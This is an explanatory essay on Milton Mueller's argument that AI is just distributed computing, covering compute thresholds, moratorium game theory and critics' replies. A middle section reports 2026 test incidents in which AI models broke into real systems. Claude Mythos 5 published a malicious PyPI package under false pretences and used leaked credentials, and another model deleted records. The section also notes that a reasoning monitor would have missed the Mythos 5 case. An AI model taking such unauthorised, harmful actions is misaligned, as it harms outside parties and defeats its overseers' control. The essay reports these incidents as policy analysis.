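# Milton Mueller's "It's Just Distributed Computing": the argument that AI is not a separate thing to govern

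## The paper, its author and who took it up

"It's Just Distributed Computing" is an article on AI policy by Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Mueller circulated a working-paper version in the summer of 2024 and published the article in the academic journal *Telecommunications Policy* in 2025. It is about AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, agreements and institutions intended to steer how people build and use AI. Mueller thinks most of this work is based on a mistake about what is being governed.

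Mueller argues that "artificial intelligence" is a label for a large and mixed set of machine learning applications, which are programs for tasks such as face recognition or conversation whose behaviour comes from data instead of rules written by a programmer. These applications depend on distributed computing, in which many machines work together over networks. Mueller calls the combined system of computing devices, networks, data and software the digital ecosystem, and he holds that the policy problems now blamed on AI grew out of it long before chatbots. Anyone who wanted to govern AI as such would therefore have to control all four parts. He prefers application-specific regulation, meaning rules for a particular use in its setting, such as police use of face recognition. He opposes a view often called AI exceptionalism, which holds that AI differs enough from other computing to need its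 own rules and institutions.

This account is based on the abstracts of the paper's two versions, a passage about moratoriums that Mueller's institute reprinted in 2026, and Mueller's interviews and later writing.

### Mueller and the government of networks

Mueller had spent his career studying who runs communication networks before he turned to AI. He directs the Internet Governance Project, a policy research and advocacy group at Georgia Tech. In *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us About the Future*, a conversation with Tech Policy Press editor Hendrix (2025), he traced his interests to the 1980s, when the United States was breaking up its telephone monopoly and European governments were privatising theirs. Mueller compares that change to the transition from feudalism to capitalism.

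Mueller knows ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, from the inside. It is a non-profit that coordinates domain names and other internet identifiers. The internet's technical community founded it in 1998 at the invitation of the Clinton administration, which wanted to keep the registries of these identifiers away from national regulators and intergovernmental bodies. But the US government kept a supervisory power over ICANN until 2016. Mueller took part in the long fight to end that power and recounted it in a 2025 book, *Declaring Independence in Cyberspace*. In a notice of the book, Georgia Tech credits the arrangement that followed with largely shielding the internet from geopolitical pressure.

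Mueller expresses distrust of states throughout the interview. He told Hendrix that states cause many of the problems people now ask them to solve, and that they are too nationalistic and militaristic to build global institutions together. He supports non-state bodies, but with reservations. He complained that ICANN dodged accountability for years and abolished its board elections after critics had won seats. He also admitted some naivety in the "multistakeholder" model, in which governments, firms and civil society take part as equals, because only specialists and interested businesses have the time. Hendrix asked what this meant for new problems such as AI, which Mueller described as "just the digital ecosystem". Mueller answered that a better balance between markets and regulation would not come from the nation state or, as far as he could see, from agreements among states. He added that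 private multistakeholder bodies did not seem able to impose hard rules either, and that he did not know where that left things.

Mueller's institute, the Internet Governance Project, shares his outlook. Its *IGP Year in Review 2025* defends non-state governance as a proven success and describes much talk about AI "safety" as cover for industrial policy. The institute has also organised a workshop on "spontaneous and emergent order" in AI governance with the Institute for Humane Studies, a classical-liberal organisation that supports academics. This background doesn't count against the article's argument, but it does explain why Mueller treats central control as a serious drawback in itself, while many writers on AI safety treat it as a drawback worth accepting.

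### The debate of 2023 and 2024

In March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter, "Pause Giant AI Experiments". The signatories asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. According to a 2026 commentary from the National University of Singapore (NUS), the purpose was to gain time for safety guardrails, but no leading laboratory stopped.

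Governments did act, on a smaller scale. Officials in Washington and Brussels wanted to single out certain general-purpose models, each of which people can put to many uses, and above all the frontier models, the most capable of their time. They chose to identify these models by compute, the processing power used to train or run a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and its developer takes on additional duties. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) records that the European threshold is still in force. President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025.

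The thresholds rested on a worked-out position called compute governance, which means steering AI development through rules on advanced chips and large data centres. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), is its best-known statement. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) quotes their main reasons: compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and it comes from a very concentrated supply chain. Outsiders can find a large data centre, a supplier can refuse to ship chips to it, and an inspector can count the chips that arrive. Data and algorithms are much harder to control in this way. Sastry and Heim's paper had nineteen authors, including OpenAI staff and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, so the position Mueller opposed had prominent support. The authors also conceded that compute is only part of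 AI governance.

By the autumn of 2024 there were a great many such initiatives. Karine Perset led work on AI at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that often drafts international policy norms. She described an uncoordinated spread of laws, codes of conduct, orders and programmes, according to the Internet Governance Project's *AI Governance Workshop Summary* (2024). California's governor had just vetoed SB 1047, a state bill on the safety of the largest AI models.

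Mueller answered the pause proposal directly in the published article. The passage is available because the Internet Governance Project reprinted it in a June 2026 post, *Anthropic Tries to Revive the "AI Pause"*, when the AI company Anthropic argued that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. Mueller saw a moratorium as a collective action problem, because it would work only if every government and every firm in the computer industry kept to it. He argued that rival powers would each gain by cheating, and would neither trust one another to stop nor open their most advanced systems to foreign inspectors.

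Mueller addressed the fear behind the letter separately. In May 2024 the institute announced a companion paper in the Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI write this paper?* (2024). The companion paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities. According to the announcement, AI governance looks so urgent partly because people believe AGI could lead to human extinction. Mueller considers AGI of that kind an illusion, and the *Journal of Cyber Policy* published his argument in December 2025 as *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). The two papers support each other. Controls on all of computing look far out of proportion as a remedy for biased software or automated propaganda, but someone who thinks human survival is at stake will weigh them differently.

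### From working paper to article

Mueller's *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), subtitled "The Political Economy of the Digital Ecosystem", is a 26-page working paper. He dated it 30 July 2024 and posted it on 1 August on SSRN, an online archive where social scientists share papers before peer review. On 20 September he had a half-hour slot to present it at TPRC, a research conference on communications and internet policy held that year at American University in Washington. *Telecommunications Policy* published the revised text as article 102917 in volume 49, issue 3. It apparently became available in early 2025, since the institute said in June 2026 that it had been published nearly a year and a half earlier.

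Between the two abstracts the argument changed its emphasis, and in one place its wording changed in a way that affects the logic.

In 2024 Mueller argued that "AI" was an unscientific name for applications so numerous, so diverse and so hard to tell apart from computing that the concept of AI governance was "meaningless". He admitted that saying AI does not exist might seem "tendentious and exaggerated", but defended the claim as a way to clear the ground. That left digital governance, meaning policy on data, semiconductors, the internet, cloud providers and software, each of which had its own history. He said little in the paper's abstract about what governments should do. He argued that attention to the whole ecosystem would help people judge whether a measure was necessary, proportionate and feasible, and see how it might harm free expression, competition and innovation. He warned that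 many current proposals were unworkable or would centralise power to an extraordinary degree, which their proposers might come to regret.

The abstract of the published article no longer includes the word "meaningless" or the remark about AI not existing. Mueller now ends by recommending that regulators concentrate on specific applications of machine learning, an approach he calls "more decentralized, freer and more effective". The supporting material is also more definite. The working paper had a broad history going back to 1940s cybernetics and discussed "some" current proposals. For the article, Mueller lists three short case studies of large-scale machine learning on the internet and five proposals for governing AI, which he compares with his four-part model of the ecosystem.

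In 2024 Mueller wrote that what we call AI "is really a globally integrated digital ecosystem". The later abstract describes AI as a set of applications that the ecosystem enables and supports. If AI were the ecosystem, there would be nothing smaller to regulate, and in 2024 he denied that anyone could draw a clear line between governing AI applications and governing the ecosystem around them. Regulating application by application requires at least a rough line around each use. Mueller did not reverse himself, since the first abstract also called AI a label for "evolving applications of computing". The later abstract keeps this second description, which allows for regulation by application.

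Mueller's objection to governing AI as such is blunter in the published abstract than it was earlier. He writes there that governing AI "means total control of distributed computing".

### Notice and engagement

The working paper had a modest readership. In just under two years, to June 2026, SSRN counted 2,043 views of the abstract and 369 downloads. These figures exclude anyone who read the article in the journal. The Social Science Research Council, an American non-profit, lists the working paper in its collection on technology and society, and the Living Library, a digest of work on innovation in governance, carries the article's abstract. Both reproduce Mueller's own words and add no assessment.

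The media also took some interest. Mueller appeared on the Information Labs podcast. The Internet Governance Project announced an interview based on the working paper with TLDR News Europe, an online video news channel, for 13 March. The notice doesn't include the year and isn't evidence that the interview was released. The conversation with Hendrix was mainly about the ICANN book and mentioned AI only in passing.

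Mueller's own institute, the Internet Governance Project, has made the most visible use of the argument. When an Indian government subcommittee published a report on AI governance guidelines, the institute told it that "advanced machine learning" would be a more accurate term than AI. The institute also used the argument in its June 2026 reply to Anthropic. One of the more recent academic citations is by Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, whose survey of what regulators could enforce once a model is in use is relevant to Mueller's doubts about feasibility.

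The article has drawn few published replies. The fullest recorded discussion took place before it came out, at a workshop for about thirty people that the institute held in Atlanta on 17 and 18 October 2024. In the programme, the Internet Governance Project's *Does AI Need Governance?* (2024), the organisers asked whether governing AI would commit people to governing every form of digital technology, which is Mueller's thesis put as a question. Mueller presented the working paper in the first session.

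Laura DeNardis, an internet-governance scholar at Georgetown University, agreed with Mueller. She saw the alarm about AI, and the attention to content at the expense of infrastructure, as a repeat of earlier arguments about the internet. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger of Oxford argued that people worry about AI because they fear losing control over their decisions, so the thing to govern is really decision-making, rather than AI or computing. He favoured "guardrails", soft nudges embedded in infrastructure. The institute's summary includes the fair criticism that nobody said much about where the guardrails would come from.

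The sharpest disagreement came from Lennart Heim, the second author of the compute paper. Heim argued that control over the worldwide distribution of computing power would give a central authority influence over which AI systems get built. Mueller also thinks that authority over AI depends on control of the hardware, but they disagree about whether anyone should want such authority. The institute replied that computing power has grown exponentially for more than fifty years and that until recently everybody thought this was a good thing. That does not address the claim that very large training runs carry a new kind of risk. The summary also assumes that regulators would measure compute in operations per second, whereas the legal thresholds count the total operations used in training, however long the run takes.

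Two other speakers came closer to Mueller's practical conclusion without adopting his premise. Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, called regulating models wildly premature but did not reject it in principle. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI, said that nobody can find safety "in" a model, because its benefits and dangers depend on how it is used and whom it affects. Strait's point is a good argument for looking at applications, but one can accept it and still believe that AI is a distinct technology.

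According to the summary, participants also agreed that the threat of human extinction should no longer be used to justify policy on machine learning. These thirty guests are a poor sample of expert opinion, since the institute that hosted them had already called the prevailing debate a "doomer" narrative. Clay Calvert, a law professor who spoke at the workshop, wrote about it the following month for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. *AI Governance* (Calvert, 2024) credits Mayer-Schönberger and Strait by name but does not mention Mueller's paper.

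## Is AI a separate thing from computing?

Mueller answers no, and the argument of the published abstract has four premises:

1. "AI" names many different machine learning applications instead of a single technology.
2. All of them run on the digital ecosystem.
3. Large-scale applications of this kind have existed since the rise of the internet, and people had the same worries about them then as they now have about AI.
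4. The growth of that system causes the policy problems. Chatbots and other recent applications do not.

Mueller concludes that AI is not a separate object of governance. He adds that even the basic idea of AI isn't new, since primitive forms date from the 1950s. Hardly anyone disputes that AI depends on the wider system, but people disagree about what causes the problems and whether his conclusion would follow even if all his premises were true.

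### The four parts of a chatbot

A chatbot needs every component of the ecosystem: devices, networks, data and software.

Computing devices do the arithmetic. The program behind a chatbot is a large language model (LLM). Developers train it by adjusting billions of numerical settings until it predicts text well. Training can take weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. More chips then compute each answer, and the user's phone or laptop displays it.

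AI depends on networks to connect its machines. Fast links inside a data centre allow thousands of chips to share one calculation, and the internet carries the question in and the answer back. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) describe the same dependence in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, a Brookings Institution commentary. They write that networks make cloud services possible and move the training data and code.

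The model learns from data, mostly text, code and images that people put online for other reasons. Developers add examples of good answers and people's ratings of the model's attempts.

Software includes the training program, the chat window, the filters that block some requests and the trained model. Much of the argument over whether AI is different is about the model, which fits awkwardly in this category. It is a file of numbers that a computer runs, so it has to count as software, and a four-part scheme puts it in the same category as a spreadsheet program. But no programmer wrote its behaviour, which emerged from the data during training.

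### Search engines in the 1990s

The abstract does not name the three case studies behind the historical claim, but Mueller uses the search engine of the 1990s as one example.

A search engine starts with a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and copies what it finds. Other programs build an index from the copies and rank the pages for each query. People complained about every stage. Website owners disliked crawlers that copied their pages and slowed their servers, and in 1994 web developers agreed on robots.txt, a file in which an owner could ask crawlers to keep out. Publishers now use the same file against crawlers that gather AI training data. Businesses that ranked low suspected bias, and outsiders could not inspect the ranking. Search engines also returned pages with false information as readily as accurate ones.

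Web search was a clear example of distributed computing. In slides for a talk, Hollmann (2007), a Google engineer, put the web at more than 20 billion pages, or over 400 terabytes. One computer would have needed about four months to read it all from disk, and storing it took about 1,000 hard drives. So Google built a reliable system out of many computers. Hollmann also listed machine learning among the ways to improve search results.

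But those slides come from 2007. Search engines in the 1990s ranked pages mainly by formulas that engineers had written, based for example on how often a search term appeared or, in Google's case, on which pages linked to which. By the usual definition that is not machine learning, because the programs did not learn their behaviour from data. The complaints therefore predate the use of machine learning in search. This supports Mueller's claim that AI did not create them, but it makes search a doubtful example of large-scale machine learning in the internet's first years.

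The complaints have also changed somewhat. At the 2025 Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting, Sandrine Elmi Hersi of the French telecoms regulator ARCEP pointed out that a chatbot gives one answer where a search engine gave hundreds of pages (Digital Watch, *WS #187 Bridging Internet AI Governance From Theory to Practice*, 2025). A chatbot can also compose a new false statement with no author to complain to, whereas a search engine leads the reader to one that somebody else wrote. Mueller would still like Elmi Hersi's remedy. ARCEP is looking at whether it can extend to AI services the non-discrimination rule it already applies to internet providers.

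### Old parts and separate law

Even if every premise is true, the conclusion doesn't follow. The first aeroplanes combined engines, wheels, wire and cloth, all of which existed before flight, and aircraft today depend on airports, fuel suppliers and weather forecasts. Countries still have separate aviation law, with licences for pilots and certificates for each design, because the combined machine does something its parts do not: it carries people at heights from which a breakdown can kill them. Whether AI needs its own law likewise depends on what it does, and we can learn little about that from the technologies it came from.

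Mueller's claim in the 2024 abstract that AI applications are "indistinguishable from computing" is a better argument than the one from ancestry. If it is right, nobody could say where a law on AI would stop. This is a serious problem for broad definitions, which can take in spam filters and route planners, but a much smaller one for frontier models, because there are few of them and companies release each one under its own name. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed export controls on two such models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) criticises the administration's policy as incoherent, but nobody had difficulty working out which models the order covered. Anthropic's difficulty was that it could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut everyone off.

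Mueller also tests whether the word "AI" adds anything by replacing it with "computing". "Computing produces biased search results" is just as true as "AI produces biased search results", and the change loses very little. A business that has dropped off the first page of results has the same grievance whether an engineer wrote the ranking rule or a program learned it from users' clicks.

The test is too easy to pass, though, because replacing a word with a broader one often leaves a sentence true. "Aircraft crash" can become "vehicles crash", but that doesn't make aviation law a mistake. A fairer test would be whether the broader word leaves out something we need to know to prevent the harm. The events of 2026 are a good case to try it on.

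That summer OpenAI disclosed that, during testing, several of its models had got into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), this prompted Anthropic to search its own records. In a September assessment, Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems. All four occurred in security exercises in which the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The model was told that it had no internet access, but the test environment had been left connected by mistake.

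Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It read that someone at its fictional target would regularly install a Python package whose name was still free on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It set out to register the name and publish malicious code under it. It needed an email address to open an account, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number it could use to get one. Eventually it found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked its login details, which Mythos 5 used to enter a real security company's database.

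Mythos 5 and the Morris worm, which spread across the internet in 1988, were both computer programs that broke into other people's systems. But Robert Morris, the graduate student who released the worm, had written its methods of attack into the code, where investigators could read them. Nobody wrote Mythos 5's plan, so to find out why the model had behaved as it did, Anthropic restarted it from points in the middle of the record, altered the evidence in front of it and counted the results. Shortly before the decision to upload the package, clearer signs of a real network raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it went on to act outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. Anyone who wants to prevent a repeat needs to know that the program's builders had to study it by experiment, and calling it "computing"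 leaves that out.

### The case for treating AI as different

Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, has called the internet and AI "different beasts". Luca Belli, a co-chair of the 2025 forum session, quoted the remark from the previous year's meeting. According to Digital Watch's record, he explained it by contrasting the open, decentralised internet with AI systems that a few companies build and keep closed. Cerf, who works for a company with large investments in AI, was less categorical that day. He pointed out that users adapt a language model to their own needs every time they prompt it, so some of the control is widely spread.

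This is a weak objection to Mueller. He claims that AI and the internet belong to one system, and parts of one system can be built differently. Google's search engine can also fairly be described as a closed service on top of an open network. Belli himself thought that twenty years of internet governance held lessons for AI. Another speaker, William Drake, suggested settling such questions piece by piece, by mapping which properties of the internet apply to which uses of AI.

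The similarity Mueller sees is mostly political. He told Hendrix that AI and cryptocurrency present "in many ways" the same problem as the internet did, a global infrastructure that territorial governments find hard to control. That may well be true, but it concerns who can govern, and we can infer little from it about whether the machines pose new dangers.

Kerry and colleagues write that advanced models are unlike earlier technologies "in their breadth, complexity, and versatility". Developers were surprised by how well language models could write computer code, and a model's abilities can change after release when other firms train it further. They also compare AI with electricity, which had countless uses but posed no immediate threat to national security, and with nuclear energy, which posed such a threat but was never a broad general-purpose technology. AI has both the wide range of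 uses and the security threat. They still recommend a loose network of institutions rather than a central authority, and cite ICANN as evidence that such arrangements can last. One can therefore believe that AI is different and still end up close to Mueller on how to govern it.

Their point about breadth also weakens the first premise. Translation, programming help and image recognition usually came from separate programs, and "AI" was a loose label for all of them. A general-purpose model can now do all three. The uses remain as varied as Mueller says, but many of them depend on a single trained model, and a fault in that model can affect them all.

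Dean Ball, who spoke at the institute's Atlanta workshop, makes a more detailed case in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He argues that if frontier systems turn out as capable as many in the industry expect, they will need a different kind of governance from the technologies of the past fifty years. He gives four reasons. Developers intend these systems to match or exceed human intellectual ability, including the ability to commit fraud and mount cyberattacks. Anyone with the software can copy it without limit. The systems improve so fast that an expensive capability costs roughly a tenth as much a year later. And researchers do not fully understand how the systems work or how to control them.

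All software can be copied, and computing has been getting cheaper for decades, though more slowly than AI has. Ball's case for treating AI separately therefore depends on his other two reasons, the range of abilities and the lack of understanding, neither of which applies to a word processor. Ball also concedes a good deal to Mueller. He doubts that any regime could cover everything people call AI, because there are too many uses and the developers are too hard to track, and he limits his proposal to the frontier.

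### Mueller's reply and the evidence of 2026

Mueller replies to such claims mainly in the companion paper, *Artificial General Intelligence*, which he first circulated as "The Myth of AGI". The Internet Governance Project listed the fallacies he finds in predictions of catastrophe. They include anthropomorphism (crediting machines with human characteristics) and the idea that a machine could have humanlike general intelligence. Mueller thinks machines pursue goals that people set for them, and that people can correct them when they go wrong.

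Mueller's argument about general intelligence is now somewhat weaker. OpenAI defines AGI by results, as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and a system could meet that definition without anything like a human mind. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that a single OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, made major gains in science, programming, cybersecurity and professional work. Regulators would have much the same worries about such a model even if Mueller is right that it doesn't have human intelligence.

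The incidents support Mueller on the question of goals, since none of the models acted as if it had ambitions of its own. Anthropic found no sign that any of them had aims beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or tried to evade oversight. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, assumed that the exercise included it because the name matched, and then downloaded user data and deleted records. An unreleased research model stopped when it worked out that its surroundings were real, but it carried on in most reruns.

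People set Mythos 5 the goal of finding a secret in a fictional company. The model itself came up with the intermediate goals of getting money, opening an account under false pretences and planting malicious code in a public repository. This makes the case less reassuring than Mueller's reply needs it to be, because a critic can worry about how machines pursue the goals we give them without supposing that they have others.

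The record on correction is mixed. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. This fits Mueller's argument well, since a badly configured network is an ordinary computing fault that can be fixed in the ordinary way. In September Anthropic withdrew that account, which had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Anthropic now blamed the models' bias towards reading evidence as simulated and their willingness to cause harm to finish a task. The first search of about 141,000 records had also missed one of the four incidents.

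In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic thinks changes to its training explain the improvement, but it found no single root cause of the original behaviour. Instructions helped only briefly. The model stopped at once in 90% of reruns when a reminder to stay within the task was the last thing it had read, but it stopped in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. One of Anthropic's newer monitoring tools, which checks a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to classify the whole setting as simulated.

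Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, the testers gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose and it still took unauthorised actions online. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in a post quoted by Axios that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer". Both companies have reasons to influence how these risks are presented. Anthropic cites the incidents to support its call to slow frontier development, but it also has products to sell, and the findings reflect badly on those products.

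Mueller's side can point out how much ordinary computer security achieved. PyPI removed the malicious package within an hour. Anthropic believes that all fifteen systems that installed it belonged to security firms, which deliberately install new packages to check them. The models were running without their usual safeguards during exercises where they were told to attack something, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in everyday use. Mueller's institute, the Internet Governance Project, had already acknowledged in June that Claude's skill at finding software flaws creates real risks, but said that these affect "any software user, not just the government".

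Preventing a repeat takes two kinds of work. The first is cutting the test environment off from the internet, which a competent network engineer could have done in 1995. The second is changing how the model behaves when it has internet access, which requires Anthropic to retrain the model, run it again and see what it does.

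## Would governing AI mean controlling all computing?

Mueller's second argument is that if AI runs on every part of the digital ecosystem, a government that wants to control AI may have to control every part too. *It's Just Distributed Computing* maps five recent proposals onto devices, networks, data and software, and concludes that authority over AI capabilities "requires systemic control of all four elements". The abstract does not list the five proposals, but one is the moratorium on frontier training.

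In the 2024 abstract, Mueller writes that AI governance presumes everything he groups under digital governance, from comprehensive rules on data to controls on making and distributing semiconductors. The list may have to be this long because people who run short of one ingredient find ways to use less of it. The Internet Governance Project's review of 2025 described how the United States cut China off from advanced chips and Chinese firms responded with software that needed less computing. To stop Chinese AI rather than just slow it, a government would have had to restrict the software as well.

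But "control of all four elements" could mean either that a rule affects something in each of the four categories or that it covers everything in them. Mueller needs the second meaning to reach "total control of distributed computing", and the mapping by itself supports only the first. American businesses, for example, must tell the tax authorities when they receive more than $10,000 in cash. That rule affects shops, banks, car dealers and their customers, but it doesn't give the government control of all cash. Whether AI rules can stay that narrow depends on their purpose.

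### The moratorium

Mueller makes a strong case against an AI moratorium. In a passage that the Internet Governance Project reprinted, he first argues that a pause would fail because rivals such as the United States, China and Russia distrust one another, dislike foreign inspection and could each gain by cheating. He adds that even if inspectors reliably caught violations, other governments could not force a large power to comply. He then says that a successful pause would involve "systematic surveillance and control of ICT capabilities worldwide" (ICT is information and communications technology).

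The obstacles in the first part have little to do with computing. Nuclear powers also distrust each other, dislike inspections, gain from cheating and cannot easily punish one another, but they have signed arms-control treaties and kept some of them for decades. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, works only with the consent of member states and cannot shut down a plant. The non-proliferation system took decades to build and still has gaps. Mueller's obstacles are good reasons to expect that an AI treaty would develop slowly and have gaps too, but they do not show that one is impossible.

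The incentive to defect also depends on how dangerous the technology is. Suppose two rival states can each pause or race, and a state gets 3 points for racing alone, 2 if both pause, 1 if both race and 0 for pausing alone. Each state then does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race, although both would prefer that both pause. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it matches Mueller's description.

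Now suppose that racing risks a disaster for everyone, so both states lose 2 points whenever either races. Racing alone is now worth 1 and a joint pause is still worth 2, so a state confident that its rival has paused will want to pause too. If the rival races, racing (−1) is better than pausing alone (−2). Game theorists call this an assurance game. Inspections could be enough here, because each side mainly needs proof that the other has paused. In the prisoner's dilemma, inspections only reveal cheating, and someone still has to punish it.

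Mueller thinks the catastrophic kind of AI is an illusion, so he has little reason to subtract the 2 points. Supporters of a pause think the danger is real, and the argument about distributed computing can't settle who is right.

### The case for watching chips

Sastry and colleagues give the main reply to the claim that governing AI would mean controlling all computing. They partly agree with Mueller, writing that it is "not feasible to regulate every instance of AI model deployment", and that doing so would not be desirable either. They want governments to focus on one input, compute, and only on the largest concentrations of it.

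The reasons they gave were that advanced chips are detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that few firms make them. The last reason is especially important. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips. TSMC relies on lithography machines that only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, can make. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing the graphics processors used in data centres. A government that wants to know where such chips go can start with a handful of companies, without monitoring the world's phones and laptops.

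Both sides cite the US government's attempts to control encryption. The Internet Governance Project recalls that the government classified encryption as a weapon in the 1970s and then spent decades trying to keep strong encryption from civilians. It considers this history a warning about national security controls. Sastry and colleagues cite the failed attempt to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s, and conclude that governments should control hardware because they cannot control algorithms. Anyone can easily copy an algorithm, but two people cannot use the same chip's full capacity at once.

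Finding the hardware is easier than finding out what people do with it, though. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre without showing whether its machines are training a language model or forecasting the weather. Inspectors need reports from the owner to learn that, and those reports may expose customers' private work and trade secrets. Sastry and colleagues accept this, and also warn that central control over compute could help powerful companies capture the regulator and help governments suppress dissent. The safeguards they recommend include excluding small-scale and non-AI computing.

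Mueller has to answer an argument for acting at the training stage. A finished model needs far fewer chips to run than to train, and people can copy it. If a dangerous model gets out, the authorities may have to search many computers for copies. Watching a few large training sites beforehand could therefore require less surveillance than policing every use afterwards.

In announcing its 2024 workshop, the Internet Governance Project wrote that some people wanted to regulate compute to give established American firms an advantage and to serve industrial policy. This may be true of some supporters, but we can't infer from their motives how much of the world's computing such a rule would cover.

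### A training run at the European threshold

Reaching the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in a hundred days would take about 2,900 data-centre chips. This assumes that each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves in training. Over a hundred days, or 8.64 million seconds, each chip would perform about 3.5 × 10²¹ of the 10²⁵ operations.

A standard Nvidia server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, according to figures Sastry and colleagues use. At that rate, the 2,900 chips would need about 3.7 megawatts before cooling, as much electricity as a few thousand American homes use. A home computer that performs 10¹³ operations per second would take 10¹² seconds, or about 32,000 years, to do the same work.

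| Training run | Chips needed for 100 days |
|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 29 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 |

A rule that applies to models trained with at least 10²⁵ floating-point operations reaches few operators. Hobbyists, schools and nearly all ordinary businesses fall far below that threshold. This seriously weakens the claim that governing AI means total control of distributed computing. Training a frontier model is distributed computing, since thousands of chips share the work, but the chips usually sit close together in large buildings with their own power supply.

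The first row of the table supports Mueller's argument more strongly. President Biden's 2023 order set a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained on biological sequence data, because a specialised model can be dangerous without being large. By the same arithmetic, a run of that size needs only 29 chips for 100 days, which many university laboratories could afford to rent. Regulators concerned with particular dangerous abilities, not only with the largest models, therefore have to watch many more people.

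### Why thresholds lose their grip

Sastry and colleagues also admit that compute becomes somewhat less governable each year, because programmers find ways to reach the same performance with fewer operations and each dollar buys more operations. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. After ten years it has fallen by a factor of 1,024, and a run that once took 2,900 chips takes three. If the ability was dangerous at the start, it presumably still is, and the regulator must now watch everyone who owns three chips. This is the best version of Mueller's argument, because a narrow rule has to keep widening until it covers a large share of computing.

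Meanwhile, the largest models use ever more compute. Ansari cites an estimate that the amount used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a fixed threshold set to catch only the largest model would be about a thousand times too low after five years, and would cover many unremarkable models. Regulators can fix this by raising the threshold, and Ansari cites a recommendation to move the European one to 10²⁶. But a higher threshold would miss more of the small models that have become capable, and catching those requires a lower one.

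Sastry and colleagues respond that the purpose of the rule matters. If governments want to oversee whichever models are most capable at the time, they can keep raising the threshold, because the newest abilities will probably still appear first at the few companies with the most compute. The early warning could be useful even if everyone has the same abilities a few years later, because it gives hospitals, banks and software companies time to prepare. If governments want to keep a certain ability out of everyone's hands permanently, compute controls will either fail or spread to more and more computing, much as Mueller says.

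Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, describe methods that reduce how much the machines in a training run have to communicate, so the work doesn't have to happen at one site. They expect this to make large runs harder to detect and shut down. Ansari reports that it is still unclear whether models trained this way can keep up with the most advanced ones.

### Ansari's assessment

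Ansari connects this trend to Mueller's article and calls Mueller's view "the strongest sceptical position in the literature", one that supporters of compute governance must answer. Ansari writes that if training continues to spread out, the physical visibility their whole approach depends on could erode within a decade. This reading gives Mueller's thesis a more technical meaning than it has in his abstracts, where "distributed" refers to networked computing in general.

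Ansari disagrees with Mueller's conclusion. He rates twenty hardware-level tools on a scale from usable now to speculative, and finds that a government can already do quite a lot within its own borders. Cloud companies keep billing records that show who used how many chips and for how long. In data centres whose operators cooperate, software can recognise AI training from power and network use with 95% accuracy. Most of what a regulator needs for a reporting rule therefore already exists, although nobody has shown that it works against deliberate deception.

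Treaties between rivals are much harder. For these, Ansari wants meters inside chips that count operations, cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model, and switches that could stop a chip from working. A moratorium would most need these tools, but they are the least mature and all still need research. States already know how to carry out physical inspections, but inspections take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

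The chip-based tools may arrive too late, and rough estimates leave little room for delay. Ansari relies on an estimate that the tools need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to spread widely. Counting from April 2026, the date of his paper, they would be in wide use between late 2031 and spring 2034. Imposing them is possible only because chipmaking is concentrated, and he expects that concentration to last until somewhere between 2032 and 2036.

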